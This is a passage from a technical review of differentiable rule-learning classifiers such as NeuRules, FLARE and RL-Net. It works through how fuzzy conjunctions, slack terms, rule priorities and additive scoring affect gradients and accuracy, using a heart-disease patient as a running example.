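- Yager: $\max\left(0,\ 1 - \left(\sum_i (1-x_i)^p\right)^{1/p}\right)$, with $p \ge 1$

The Łukasiewicz form adds up how far each condition falls short of 1 and subtracts the total from 1, with a floor of 0. The patient's shortfalls of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 total 1.2, so the rule's truth is 0. The Yager form raises each shortfall to a power $p$, adds the results and takes the $p$-th root before subtracting from 1. It equals the Łukasiewicz form at $p = 1$ and approaches the minimum as $p$ grows. At $p = 2$ the patient's combined shortfall is $\sqrt{0.86} \approx 0.93$, which leaves a truth of 0.07. The product also gives 0.07, and the minimum gives 0.1.

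The derivatives differ much more than these values. For the product, the derivative with respect to one condition is the product of all the others, so it is $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$ for the thallium condition and only $0.8 \times 0.1 = 0.08$ for the blood-pressure condition. For the minimum, the derivative is 1 for the lowest condition and 0 for the rest. Van Krieken and colleagues consider this inefficient because the computer evaluates every input but only one has a nonzero derivative.

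The Łukasiewicz form gives this patient no gradient, because a small change in any condition leaves the truth at 0. Van Krieken and colleagues prove that, for $n$ conditions, its derivative is non-zero on only $1/n!$ of all possible combinations of truths. That is half of them for two conditions, a sixth for three and fewer than one in three million for ten. The Yager form has a smaller flat region. At $p = 2$ it gives a gradient wherever the squared shortfalls add up to less than 1, which covers 79 percent of combinations for two conditions, 52 percent for three and 0.25 percent for ten.

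The product has no flat region, but it shrinks as a rule gets longer. Twenty conditions at 0.9 give a truth of 0.12. At the starting temperature of NeuRules, a value in the middle of an interval can have a truth of only 0.58. If a rule had such a condition on each of the 15 heart features, the product would be about 0.0003. With the 286 features of the Juvenile dataset, it would be about $10^{-68}$, which is too small for a 32-bit floating-point number to represent.

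Van Krieken and colleagues avoid the underflow by adding logarithms instead of multiplying truths. The derivative of $\sum_i \log x_i$ with respect to $x_i$ is $1/x_i$, which doesn't depend on the other conditions. This works when the logarithm is used directly in the loss. As *logLTN* (2023) points out, a system that mixes ordinary and logarithmic truths cannot handle some formulas, such as "either everything is $P$ or everything is $Q$". A rule classifier has a similar problem, because it needs the truth itself to weigh one rule against another. Converting the logarithm back to a truth multiplies every derivative by the rule's truth, which reintroduces the small factor.

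The product has worked well for short rules. *Neuro-Symbolic Inductive Logic Programming with Logical Neural Networks* (Sen, de Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) cites an experiment by Evans and Grefenstette in which the product seemed to work best of several t-norms for learning logical rules. FLARE also uses the product, with at most three conditions per rule.

### Weighted ANDs in Logical Neural Networks and RULES

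A t-norm has nothing to train. Sen and colleagues argue that training should fit the AND to the data along with the rules, and they use Logical Neural Networks, which attach a weight to each condition. Their AND generalises the Łukasiewicz form:

$$\mathrm{AND}(x) = \min\left(1,\ \max\left(0,\ \beta - \sum_i w_i(1-x_i)\right)\right).$$

With $\beta$ and all the weights equal to 1, this is the Łukasiewicz AND. The larger a condition's weight, the more a shortfall in that condition lowers the value of the conjunction.

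Arbitrary weights would not give an AND, so Sen and colleagues add constraints. The user picks a number $\alpha$ between one half and 1. A truth of at least $\alpha$ counts as high and a truth of at most $1-\alpha$ as low. One low condition must make the result low, and if all conditions are high the result must be high:

$$\beta - \alpha w_i \le 1-\alpha \ \text{ for every } i, \qquad \beta - (1-\alpha)\sum_i w_i \ge \alpha.$$

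For two conditions and $\alpha = 0.7$, the smallest solution is $\beta = 3.1$ with both weights at 4. If both conditions have a value of 0.7, the conjunction is then 0.7, compared with 0.4 in the Łukasiewicz form. For $n$ conditions, the constraints have a solution only if $\alpha$ exceeds $n/(n+1)$, so the minimum $\alpha$ rises with the number of conditions.

The constraints also rule out a weight of zero. The second forces $\beta$ to be at least $\alpha$, and the first then forces every weight to be at least $(2\alpha-1)/\alpha$, which is positive. Training therefore cannot shorten a rule by zeroing a weight, and Sen and colleagues use a separate component to choose the conditions. The constraints also require special training algorithms, since ordinary gradient descent does not respect them. The flat region remains. With three conditions and $\alpha = 0.9$, one solution is $\beta = 1.3$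 with weights of 4/3, which gives the patient a sum of −0.3 that the formula replaces with 0.

RULES, the network for event sequences, keeps the weighted sum but drops every constraint except that weights cannot be negative. It also replaces the cut-offs at 0 and 1 with a sigmoid. In the notation used here, the AND in *What Comes Next and Why* is

$$\sigma\left(\frac{1}{t}\sum_i w_i\left(x_i - 1 + \frac{t}{2}\right) - \ln t\right).$$

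This function becomes an AND only as the temperature $t$ goes to 0. If every condition with a positive weight is fully true, the argument of the sigmoid is $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i + \ln(1/t)$, which grows without bound, so the rule's truth goes to 1. If one of these conditions has a truth below 1, it adds the negative term $-w_i(1-x_i)/t$, which grows faster than the logarithm, so the rule's truth goes to 0. With all weights at 1, the patient's rule has a truth of 0.57 at $t = 1$ and 0.0003 at $t = 0.1$. Three fully true conditions give 0.82 and 0.98 at the same temperatures. In the limit, even a condition with a truth of 0.99 brings the rule's truth to 0, so the predicates must be hard by the time $t$ nears 0.

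The term $t/2$ keeps the sum from being so negative at the start that the sigmoid is flat. Without $-\ln t$, a rule whose conditions all hold would stay at $\sigma\left(\frac{1}{2}\sum_i w_i\right)$ and never reach 1. RULES also starts with small weights, on average $1/\sqrt{I}$ for $I$ predicates. With 100 predicates, the sigmoid's argument then ranges from about −5 when all are false to about 5 when all are true.

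To keep the weights from becoming negative, RULES computes each one from an unrestricted number $u$ as $t\ln(1+e^{u/t})$, a smooth version of "$u$ if positive, otherwise 0". While the temperature $t$ is above zero, a condition with a negative $u$ still gets some gradient and can return to the rule.

### The weighted harmonic mean

The conjunction that NeuRules takes over from SyFlow is the weighted harmonic mean of the truths:

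$$h = \frac{\sum_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i / x_i}.$$

With equal weights, the patient's rule has a truth of $3/(1/0.9 + 1/0.8 + 1/0.1) = 3/12.36 = 0.24$. If a condition with a positive weight goes to 0, its reciprocal goes to infinity and the rule's truth goes to 0. If all conditions are 1, the rule's truth is 1. A condition with zero weight drops out of both sums. Only the ratios between the weights affect the rule's truth.

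The harmonic mean is not a t-norm, because adding a fully true condition raises the result. Nine conditions at 1 and one at 0.1 give 0.53, so a long rule can be about half true even when one of its conditions nearly fails. However, the mean does not shrink as conditions are added at the same value. Fifteen conditions at 0.58 give 0.58, while their product is 0.0003. This suits NeuRules, where every rule has an interval for every feature and training has to remove most of these intervals.

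The weights also make the soft rule differ from the hard one, in which any condition with a positive weight counts in full. If the thallium condition has a weight of 0.01 and the other two have weights of 1, the soft rule's value for the patient rises from 0.24 to 0.82.

The table compares the ANDs for this patient, with all weights equal to 1. The last three columns give the derivative of the rule's truth with respect to each condition.

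| AND | Rule's truth | Blood pressure (0.9) | ST depression (0.8) | Thallium (0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product | 0.072 | 0.08 | 0.09 | 0.72 |
| Minimum | 0.100 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Yager, $p=2$ | 0.073 | 0.11 | 0.22 | 0.97 |
| RULES, $t=1$ | 0.574 | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Harmonic mean | 0.243 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 1.96 |

In RULES, each condition's derivative is proportional to its weight, however true the condition is. The other functions that pass any gradient concentrate it on the condition that most limits the rule's truth value.

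### When a condition is completely false

When the truth of the thallium condition is exactly 0, the product's derivative with respect to it is still $0.9 \times 0.8 = 0.72$, because that derivative doesn't include the condition's own truth as a factor. The derivatives with respect to the other two conditions do include it, so they are 0. Similarly, as $x_k$ goes to 0, the harmonic mean's derivative with respect to $x_k$ approaches $\sum_i w_i / w_k$, which is 3 here, and its derivatives with respect to the other conditions go to 0. These zeros make sense because improving the blood-pressure condition could not switch the rule on while the thallium condition is false.

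If two conditions have a truth of zero, every derivative of the product is zero, because each is the product of the other conditions' truths and at least one of those is zero. The harmonic mean does better when the low truths are small but not exactly zero. For truths of 0.9, 0.01 and 0.01, it gives each of the two low conditions a derivative of 0.74, compared with 0.009 under the product.

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez faced this problem in FLARE, whose labels can have a truth of exactly 0. If two conditions of a rule are false on every training case, the rule gets no gradient from the classification loss, and FLARE replaces it with a new random rule after the epoch (one pass through the data). For features with few categories, FLARE also computes the gradient as if a non-matching category had a truth of 0.1 instead of 0.

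Even when a false condition gets a signal, little of it may reach the cut-off, because the signal must also pass through the soft predicate, which is nearly flat far from its cut-off. For a "no" in the yes-or-no thallium column, with the cut-off at 0.5 and a temperature of 0.05, the predicate's derivative is about 0.0009. Multiplying this by the 3 from the harmonic mean gives about 0.003. The cut-off therefore hardly moves when the condition is clearly false for a patient, whichever AND joins it to the others. To let the rule apply to this patient, training would have to drop the condition by lowering its weight.

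For the harmonic mean, the derivative with respect to a weight has a simple form. With $W = \sum_i w_i$,

$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_i} = \frac{h}{W}\left(1 - \frac{h}{x_i}\right).$$

The derivative of the rule's truth with respect to a condition's weight is positive if the condition is truer than the rule as a whole and negative if it is less true. For the patient with the original truths, the three derivatives are 0.059, 0.056 and −0.115. The negative one belongs to the thallium condition, so lowering that condition's weight would raise the rule's truth.

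But the factor $h$ in front goes to 0 as the truth of the false condition goes to 0. If the truth of the thallium condition falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the derivative for its weight shrinks from −0.115 to −0.019, and at a truth of 0.001 it is −0.002. At 0, the condition blocks the rule completely, and gradient descent cannot remove it because the derivatives for all the weights are 0.

Xu and colleagues describe the problem more broadly, writing that the gradients for the conditions and their weights all approach zero. This is true for the weights and the other conditions, but the derivative with respect to the false condition's own truth is still $W/w_k$. That derivative is of little use when the condition's predicate is flat.

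### The slack term in NeuRules

Xu and colleagues solve this by adding a small slack $\eta$ to every truth, so that no reciprocal can become infinite:

$$h = \frac{W}{\sum_i w_i\,\dfrac{1+\eta}{x_i+\eta}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{\epsilon}{W}.$$

The factor $1+\eta$ ensures that a fully true condition still contributes exactly $w_i$, so a rule whose conditions all hold still has a truth of 1. A false condition now contributes a large but finite amount, and the rule's truth stays slightly above 0.

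The worst case, in which the rule's truth is as high as possible despite a false condition, is a rule with one condition $l$ at 0 and all the others at 1. The denominator is then

$$(W - w_l) + w_l\,\frac{1+\eta}{\eta} = W + \frac{w_l}{\eta}.$$

Dividing $W$ by this and using $\eta W = \epsilon$ gives

$$h \le \frac{\epsilon}{w_l + \epsilon}.$$

Because $\eta$ is $\epsilon$ divided by the total weight, the bound depends only on the weight of the false condition, not on how many other conditions the rule has. With $\epsilon = 0.001$, a false condition of weight 1 keeps the rule's truth below 0.001, and one of weight 0.099 keeps it below 0.01. At a weight of 0.001, the bound is one half, so the condition has almost no effect on the soft rule.

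Xu and colleagues note that to keep the remaining truth below some level $C$, each weight must be either zero or larger than $\epsilon/C$. Their training objective doesn't enforce this, so a condition whose weight falls in between has little effect during training but applies fully in the final rule.

The slack gives the weight of a false condition a signal again. If the other conditions are true, the derivative is that of the bound:

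$$\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_l} = -\frac{\epsilon}{(w_l+\epsilon)^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.001$, this is −0.001 at a weight of 1, −0.098 at 0.1 and −8.3 at 0.01. The signal therefore gets stronger as a weight falls, which helps the weight reach zero.

The slack has almost no effect on the derivatives for the other conditions. When the thallium condition in the patient's rule is 0, the derivatives for blood pressure and ST depression are about 0.0000004 and 0.0000005.

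Xu and colleagues also analyse the sign of the gradient on each weight. For a false condition, the gradient is always negative. For a fully true condition, they call it strictly positive in the main text but prove only that it is non-negative in the appendix. This gradient is zero when every condition in the rule is exactly true or exactly false, as can be seen from the bound, which does not contain the weights of the true conditions. For a partly true condition, the sign depends on how the condition compares with the others. Without slack, the formula above shows that the gradient is positive if the condition is truer than the rule.

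### Which conditions lose their weight

From these signs, Xu and colleagues conclude that the conjunction prunes rules automatically. In their appendix they write that the weights of inactive conditions "shrink on every update". This does not follow, because the derivative they analyse is that of the rule's truth, and gradient descent follows the derivative of the loss. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_l} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\cdot\frac{\partial h}{\partial w_l}.$$

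The second factor is negative for a false condition. The first factor is negative if a higher truth value for this rule would improve the prediction, and the weight then shrinks. If a higher truth value would make the prediction worse, the first factor is positive and the weight grows.

The blood-pressure rule predicts "no heart disease". Suppose its conditions have truths 0.9, 0.8 and 0.1 for a healthy patient. The prediction would be right for her, so a higher truth $h$ for the whole rule lowers the loss. If $\partial L/\partial h$ is −1 and the step size is 0.01, the weight of the thallium condition falls from 1 to 0.9988. For an ill patient with the same test results, the prediction would be wrong. If $\partial L/\partial h$ is 1, the weight rises from 1 to 1.0012.

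"Thallium normal" belongs in the rule because it is false for many ill patients and so keeps the rule from applying to them. If false conditions always lost weight, training would remove useful conditions like this one. Instead, gradient descent removes conditions that mostly block the rule where its answer would have been right.

A condition can also be irrelevant without being false. Suppose a feature is unrelated to the disease and its condition is false for half of the healthy patients and half of the ill ones. The pushes from the two groups then oppose each other, and how far they cancel depends on the group sizes and how much each patient contributes to the loss. The pruning argument doesn't apply to a condition that is true for everyone, even though such a condition makes the rule longer.

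The coverage penalty in the NeuRules loss may also help prune conditions. Xu and colleagues penalise a rule if its average share in the predictions is below 0.2 or above 0.9. A rule with many false conditions has a low truth value for most cases, so it tends to have a small share. The penalty then favours a higher truth value, even for cases that the rule would classify wrongly, which lowers the weights of the false conditions. The shares of all rules add up to one, so at most five of the ten rules in the main experiments can reach 0.2, and at least half are penalised at any time. Xu and colleagues attribute the short rules to the conjunction and stress that they need no explicit penalty on length, but do not test the conjunction without the coverage penalty.

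### Training without the slack

To measure the effect of the slack, Xu and colleagues retrained NeuRules without it ($\epsilon = 0$). They write that this lowers the weighted F1 score by 0.35 on average and gives worse results on every dataset. But in their appendix table, the average drop is 0.33, and both versions score 0.90 on Phishing.

The loss is very large by either figure, apparently because the model without slack often predicts the same class for every case. On 17 of the 20 datasets, its score is exactly what a model would get by doing this. On the heart data, for example, the score falls from 0.80 to 0.40, the score for calling all 270 patients healthy. On some datasets the predicted class is the smaller one. For Hepatitis, 123 of 155 patients are in the positive class, but the score of 0.07 matches a model that always predicts the negative class.

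So the experiment mostly compares NeuRules with models that failed to train. On the three remaining datasets, the losses are 0.16 (Titanic), 0.10 (Credit Screening) and 0 (Phishing). The slack is clearly essential to NeuRules as built, but the average of 0.33 is a poor measure of how much it improves a model that trains successfully. The longer rules that Xu and colleagues report without slack probably also come mostly from failed models.

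Vanishing gradients may not have caused the failures. Xu and colleagues mention that the version without slack sometimes produced numbers too large for the computer. At a temperature of 0.05, a value 4.5 units outside its interval has a truth of about $10^{-39}$, and the reciprocal is too large for a 32-bit number. An outlier can lie that far away on standardised features, but not on features scaled to run from 0 to 1. The slack also prevents this overflow, because it limits each reciprocal to $(1+\eta)/\eta$, about 3,000 for three conditions of weight 1 and $\epsilon = 0.001$. An experiment that limited the reciprocals but still passed no gradient to the weights of false conditions could separate the two explanations.

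SyFlow learned its subgroups with the plain harmonic mean, so the formula can work without slack in some settings. But SyFlow looks for one unusual group at a time, while NeuRules trains ten rules that compete for each case.

### Other conjunctions in FLARE

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tried two alternatives to the product in FLARE. One was the Yager form, which they say van Krieken and colleagues recommend for conjunctions. Van Krieken and colleagues also call this form "of little use" for combining many statements at once, and *logLTN* cites their paper in support of the product.

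The Yager form did badly in FLARE. Most rules that could have two conditions ended up with one, and the average number of conditions per rule was 1.09, compared with 1.29 for the product. The number of rules that decided at least one case fell from 27.8 to 19.6. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez attribute this to the flat region, where a rule's truth is exactly 0 and no gradient passes back through it. A rule with a single condition has no such region, because the Yager form then equals the truth of that condition. After this result, they stopped testing other t-norms systematically.

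The second alternative keeps the product but changes its gradient. It comes from RRL, a rule network from 2021 that was built for longer rules. In place of the rule's truth $T$, training differentiates

$$\frac{1}{1-\log T}.$$

The derivative of this expression with respect to $\log T$ is $1/(1-\log T)^2$, whereas for the ordinary product it is $T$. For the patient's rule, with $T = 0.072$, the two are almost equal, at 0.076 and 0.072. At $T = 0.001$, RRL's derivative is 16 times the product's, and at $T = 10^{-10}$ it is 0.0017, while the product's is $10^{-10}$.

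On 42 datasets, this gradient changed FLARE's macro-F1 by −0.13 points on average, with 15 wins, 13 ties and 14 losses ($p = 0.98$). It can help FLARE only a little because most of FLARE's rules have a single condition, for which the gradient was left unchanged, and the others have at most three. RRL's gradient makes the greatest difference when a rule's truth is extremely small. Three conditions at 0.1 give a truth of 0.001, so FLARE's rules reach such small truths only when a condition is very close to 0.

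FLARE also has its own way of changing a rule's length. Each rule has a fixed number of slots for conditions, and every slot after the first has a trainable switch. A slot that is off has a truth of 1, so it leaves the product unchanged. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez derive that only cases for which the rule's truth should be lower can turn a slot on. In NeuRules, the same cases increase the weight of a false condition.

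## How several rules produce one prediction

A patient often satisfies several rules at once, and those rules may give different answers, so the model must combine them into one prediction. As before, $T_r$ is the truth of rule $r$ for a given patient.

### Rule sets

All rules in DR-Net give the same answer, such as "ill", and the model predicts it if at least one rule applies. Qiao and colleagues build this OR from a sum:

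$$y = \sum_r m_r T_r - 0.5.$$

Each selector $m_r$ is 0 or 1, and training can remove a rule by setting its selector to 0. If none of the remaining rules applies, $y$ is −0.5 and the answer is "healthy". A single applicable rule raises $y$ to 0.5, which changes the answer to "ill".

During training, a sigmoid converts $y$ into a probability of illness, which is 0.38 if no rule applies, 0.62 if one does and 0.82 if two do. A second rule doesn't change the prediction for an ill patient, but it lowers the loss, so gradient descent favours overlapping rules. A penalty on size works against this by adding one unit for every rule that stays in the set, plus one for each of its conditions.

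No rule can lower the sum, so if one rule wrongly applies to a healthy patient, the prediction is wrong whatever the other rules do.

With more than two classes, each class needs its own rule set, and the sets can contradict each other. In *Learning Interpretable Rules from Neural Networks*, Seifi, Sukianto and colleagues (2025) tried separate rule sets for five hand gestures recorded by radar, but switched to rule lists because the rules for different gestures were not mutually exclusive. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also trained one DR-Net per class, and when a case matched several classes, they chose the most frequent of those classes.

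### Rule lists with a fixed order

RL-Net numbers its rules before training and lets a rule decide only if no earlier rule applies. Dierckx and colleagues do this with a layer whose weights never change:

$$a_k = \max\Big(0,\ T_k - \sum_{l<k} T_l\Big), \qquad a_{\text{default}} = \max\Big(0,\ 1 - \sum_l T_l\Big).$$

Suppose rules 2 and 3 apply and rule 1 does not. Then $a_2 = 1$, while $a_3 = \max(0, 1-1) = 0$ and the default is $\max(0, 1-2) = 0$, so only rule 2 counts. A final layer learns which class each rule predicts. (The paper prints the condition on the indices the wrong way round, which would make later rules block earlier ones.)

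Training chooses every rule's conditions and class, so any rule could in principle end up in any position. But Seifi and colleagues found that the early rules disappeared during training and the late ones remained, often with many conditions. They attribute this to vanishing gradients from multiplying truth values, but RL-Net's AND adds up its conditions instead of multiplying them.

The formula for $a_k$ suggests another explanation. When rule 5 decides a case correctly, raising $a_5$ lowers the loss. The truths of rules 1 to 4 are subtracted in $a_5$, so gradient descent pushes them down. If rule 5 is wrong, gradient descent pushes them up, regardless of what those four rules would answer. The downward pushes outweigh the upward ones as long as training is still strengthening rule 5's answer. Rules after the fifth get no gradient from this case, because the maximum in their formula is flat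 at 0. Rule 1 therefore gets these pushes from cases decided by any later rule, while the last rule gets them only from cases decided by the default.

### Learned priorities in NeuRules

Xu and colleagues give each rule a trainable positive number $p_r$, its priority. The finished list uses the answer of the rule with the largest product $T_r\,p_r$. A rule that does not apply has a product of 0, so the list uses the applicable rule with the highest priority. If no rule applies, the list uses the default.

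During training, each rule instead gets a share of the prediction:

$$I_r = \frac{e^{(T_r p_r + g_r)/t}}{\sum_q e^{(T_q p_q + g_q)/t}}, \qquad s_c = \sum_r I_r\, v_{rc}.$$

Here $v_{rc}$ is the score that rule $r$ gives to class $c$, $s_c$ is the blended score, and $t$ is a temperature separate from the one used in the predicates. The $g_r$ are random numbers drawn from a Gumbel distribution. They make this a Gumbel-softmax, a standard way to train through a discrete choice. The temperature $t$ stays at 1 for the first half of training and then falls steadily to 0.1.

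If only one of ten rules applies and its priority is 3, then without noise its share at $t = 1$ is $e^3/(e^3+9) = 0.69$, and the nine inapplicable rules split the rest. At $t = 0.1$ its share is almost 1. In a training run on the heart data, the applicable rule with the highest priority had an average share of 0.75 at the start and 0.99 at the end.

The derivative of the loss with respect to a priority shows how the order changes:

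$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial p_r} = \frac{T_r I_r}{t} \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c}\,(v_{rc} - s_c).$$

Each case that a rule applies to pushes the rule up the list if the rule's own scores would improve on the blend, and down if they would make the blend worse.

Xu and colleagues write that the soft choice converges to the strict one "with high probability" as the temperature falls. Convergence also requires the priorities to move far enough apart, because the noise does not shrink with the temperature. In the example, one of the nine inapplicable rules would have the largest noisy score in 31 percent of the draws, at any temperature. Lowering the temperature only brings each draw closer to selecting a single rule. The finished list contains no noise.

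The coverage penalty discourages a very small or very large average share, $\text{cov}_r$, for any rule. For $k$ rules it is

$$R = \frac{1}{k}\sum_r \Big[\max(0,\ 0.2 - \text{cov}_r)^2 + \max(0,\ \text{cov}_r - 0.9)^2\Big].$$

Xu and colleagues multiply the penalty by 0.4 and add it to the loss. They compare it to the minimum number of cases that decision trees often require in a leaf. With ten rules, however, the penalty also pushes the rules towards equal shares of the cases. It is 0.01 if every rule has a tenth of the cases, 0.02 if five rules have a fifth each, and 0.037 if one rule has them all.

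### What a fixed order costs

To test the learned order, Xu and colleagues retrained NeuRules with fixed priorities on 20 datasets. The weighted F1 score fell by 0.05 on average.

Five datasets account for nearly all of this drop. The score fell by 0.36 on Ring, 0.21 on Phoneme, 0.14 on Adult, 0.11 on Credit Card and 0.09 on Juvenile. The average drop on the other 15 datasets was 0.004. On four of the five (all except Ring), the fixed-order score is exactly what a model gets by always predicting the larger class, so training probably failed there.

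Xu and colleagues' table doesn't support their suggestion that order matters most for large datasets. They name Credit Card and Adult as the largest drops, but Ring and Phoneme also drop, with only 7,400 and 5,404 cases, and Electricity, the largest dataset with 45,312, loses nothing.

Fixing the priorities also stops them from growing, so a rule cannot become more dominant over the noise. An experiment that fixed the order but let the gaps between priorities grow would measure the value of the order itself. In the evidence so far, learned priorities sometimes prevent a large failure and otherwise make little difference.

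### Additive rule models

In an additive rule model, the score $s_c$ of each class is its starting score plus the points $w_{rc}$ of every rule that applies.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) introduced RRL in *Scalable Rule-Based Representation Learning for Interpretable Classification*. It combines hard rules with weights that can take any value. They trained it to predict which customers of a bank will open a term deposit after a sales call. The rule with the largest weight, 0.995, covers married customers with a balance between −122.5 and 2606.1, fewer than five calls in the current campaign, and a successful result in an earlier campaign. Many other rules have small weights and adjust the score slightly. According to Wang and colleagues, these rules make the model more accurate but less interpretable. A stronger penalty on the weights leaves fewer of these rules.

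Soegeng and colleagues also put the original features into the sum, so TT-Sparse needs no rule for a simple linear trend.

The 27-year-old in FLARE who is "young" to degree 0.92 is a woman with a master's degree, and the model predicts whether she earns at most 50,000 dollars. The score starts at −1.13. Living outside a family adds 1.79, and "age is young" adds $1.13 \times 0.92 = 1.04$. Her postgraduate education subtracts 0.73. Four more rules together add about 1.4, and another 28 rules, each at most 0.10 true, add roughly 0.5 in total. The final score is 2.85, so the model predicts "at most 50,000".

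The derivative of the loss with respect to a rule's truth is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial T_r} = \sum_c \frac{\partial L}{\partial s_c}\, w_{rc},$$

which does not contain $T_r$. Even a rule that does not apply to a case gets a signal from it, and no other rule can block that signal as an earlier rule does in RL-Net. The signal must still pass through the conjunction to reach the conditions.

### The same two rules with different answers

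In the heart-disease list, rule A predicts "ill" for women aged 45.5 to 66.4 without chest pain, and rule B, the blood-pressure rule, predicts "healthy". The list uses A's prediction if A applies, B's if only B applies, and "ill" if neither does. In an additive model with invented points, the score for illness starts at 0.2, A adds 1 if it applies, B subtracts 1.5 if it applies, and a positive total means "ill".

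| Rules that apply | List | Additive score | Additive model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only A | ill | 1.2 | ill |
| Only B | healthy | −1.3 | healthy |
| A and B | ill | −0.3 | healthy |
| Neither | ill | 0.2 | ill |

The models disagree about patients to whom both rules apply, such as the 50-year-old woman with no chest pain and good test results. The list stops at A, while the additive model counts both rules, and B outweighs A.

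If A had 2 points, the additive model would make the same predictions as the list for all four kinds of patient. For two classes, an additive model can reproduce any rule list if each rule has more points than all later rules combined, for example 4, 2 and 1. It can also reproduce a rule set, because DR-Net's OR is a sum that starts at −0.5 and adds one point for each rule that applies.

Expressing an additive model as a rule set can take many more rules. Suppose a patient is ill if at least five of ten warning signs are present. An additive model needs ten rules with one condition and one point each. A rule set needs a separate rule for every combination of five signs, which makes 252 rules with five conditions each.

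### Keeping the rules and refitting the weights

Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez measured how much accuracy depends on the points. They tested four published learners (RRL, RL-Net, DR-Net and GradTree) on 42 datasets from the OpenML-CC18 collection, each with 500 to 67,557 cases. GradTree is a decision tree trained by gradient descent, and each path to a leaf counts as a rule.

They first trained each learner as published, then kept its rules, turned each rule into a column of zeros and ones, and fitted a logistic regression to these columns. The regression changes only the points each rule gives to each class. For comparison, they fitted the same regression to an equal number of random rules. The scores are macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over five folds and three random seeds.

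| Learner | As published | Own rules, refitted | Gain | Random rules, refitted | Own minus random |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRL | 67.00 | 71.34 | 4.35 | 66.26 | 5.08 |
| RL-Net | 63.53 | 66.64 | 3.11 | 52.49 | 14.15 |
| DR-Net | 57.89 | 59.49 | 1.60 | 51.16 | 8.34 |
| GradTree | 60.76 | 61.51 | 0.76 | 51.82 | 9.70 |

Refitting improved RRL on 38 of the 42 datasets and made it worse on one. The gains for RRL, RL-Net and GradTree are statistically significant. Refitting improved DR-Net on 13 datasets and made it worse on 8, and its gain is not statistically significant ($p = 0.62$).

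The four gains have different causes. For RL-Net, the regression replaces the rule list with a sum as well as refitting the weights, so the 3.11-point gain reflects both changes. In GradTree, exactly one leaf applies to each case, so refitting can only correct the leaves' predictions. RRL already used a sum, yet it gains the most, apparently because its training finds useful rules but not the best weights for them.

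Part of the gains may come from class balancing, because the regression gives rare classes as much total weight as common ones, which tends to raise macro-F1. A learner trained without this balancing would gain from adding it alone, and the study does not separate this effect from the rest of the gains. The study also leaves out NeuRules.

### Many random rules against fewer learned ones

Learned rules beat an equal number of random ones by 5 to 14 points, so learning the rules does help. But Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez also built 30 completely random trees of depth 5, with up to 960 leaves in total, and fitted the leaf weights with the same regression. This model scored 72.24, higher than all four learners, even with their refitted weights, and higher than RRL with tuned settings, which scored 69.99.

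The two results are consistent because the random trees differ in size from all of the learners. A learned rule is more useful than a random one, but hundreds of random rules can be more useful than a smaller number of learned ones. Every case also falls into exactly one leaf of each of the 30 trees, so 30 rules always apply. Fitting 960 weights is itself a kind of search, since the regression can give useful leaves many points and useless ones almost none.

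FLARE allows a more controlled comparison, because its search can be switched off while everything else stays the same. The rules then keep their random initial conditions, and training adjusts only the points and starting scores. With 100 one-condition rules, FLARE scores 71.26 without search and 73.62 with it. Merging eight such models, each trained on a different split of the data, raises these scores to 74.79 and 75.70. So eight times as many random rules beat the original 100 learned ones, and the advantage of searching shrinks from 2.36 points to 0.92. (Merging also averages out chance differences between the models, so the number of rules may not explain the whole improvement.)

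For rules with one condition, the search can be unnecessary. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez gave FLARE one rule for every combination of a feature and a label, and it scored 74.21, 0.59 points more than with 100 searched rules. Adding 20 searched two-condition rules raised the score by another 0.28 points, which could be chance. Adding 20 random two-condition rules instead lowered it by 0.37 points.

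### Where searching for rules matters

Search matters more when there are far more possible conditions than rules. With 960 rules for 112 yes-or-no attributes of birds, FLARE scored 39.07 with search and 39.46 without it. But on networks of scientific papers, where the conditions concern thousands of words, search raised accuracy from 70.4 to 78.0 percent on PubMed, from 41.8 to 51.7 percent on Citeseer, and by more than 20 points on Cora. Random combinations of rare words almost never apply. If two words each occur independently in 1 percent of papers, only one paper in 10,000 contains both.

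Search can also help find the right rules even when it doesn't improve accuracy. Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez created four artificial tasks in which a known conjunction of ten yes-or-no concepts defines each class. A version of FLARE with eight merged models scored 100 both with and without search. With search, its rules included exact matches for 90 percent of the true conjunctions, compared with 42 percent without it. Many random rules can together produce the right answers even if none of them is the rule that generated the data. This matters to someone who reads the rules to learn about the disease and not only to check a prediction.

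### Letting only the strongest rules decide

A prediction that adds up dozens of rules takes a long time to read, so Fumanal-Idocin and Andreu-Perez tested shorter sums. FLARE performed almost as well using only the 20 largest contributions to each decision. With only the ten largest, its macro-F1 fell by one point on average: 2.44 points on datasets with more than two classes and 0.32 on those with two. It fell by 3.17 points when only the five rules with the highest truth counted.

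They also tried letting each rule give points to only one class, as in a rule list or classical rule set. On the one two-class dataset in this test, the score hardly changed (+0.64), because taking points from one class has the same effect as giving them to the other. On the three datasets with more classes, the score fell by 5.35 to 27.61. With several classes, a condition may be good evidence against one class without favouring any particular one of the others, and a rule that can only give points to one class cannot express this.

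These losses do not carry over directly to NeuRules or RL-Net. Most FLARE rules have a single condition and provide only part of the evidence for a prediction, whereas a rule in a list can combine many conditions and determines the prediction by itself.

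## Turning soft rules into hard rules during training

A finished NeuRules list has exact cut-offs, but the network's cut-offs stay soft until the very end of training by gradient descent. Converting the network into the list can change the predictions, so how training approaches the conversion affects the quality of the final rules.

### A training run in NeuRules

On the heart data, NeuRules trains ten rules over fifteen features, with 480 adjustable numbers in total. Each rule has a lower bound, an upper bound and a condition weight for every feature, plus one priority and a score for each of the two classes.

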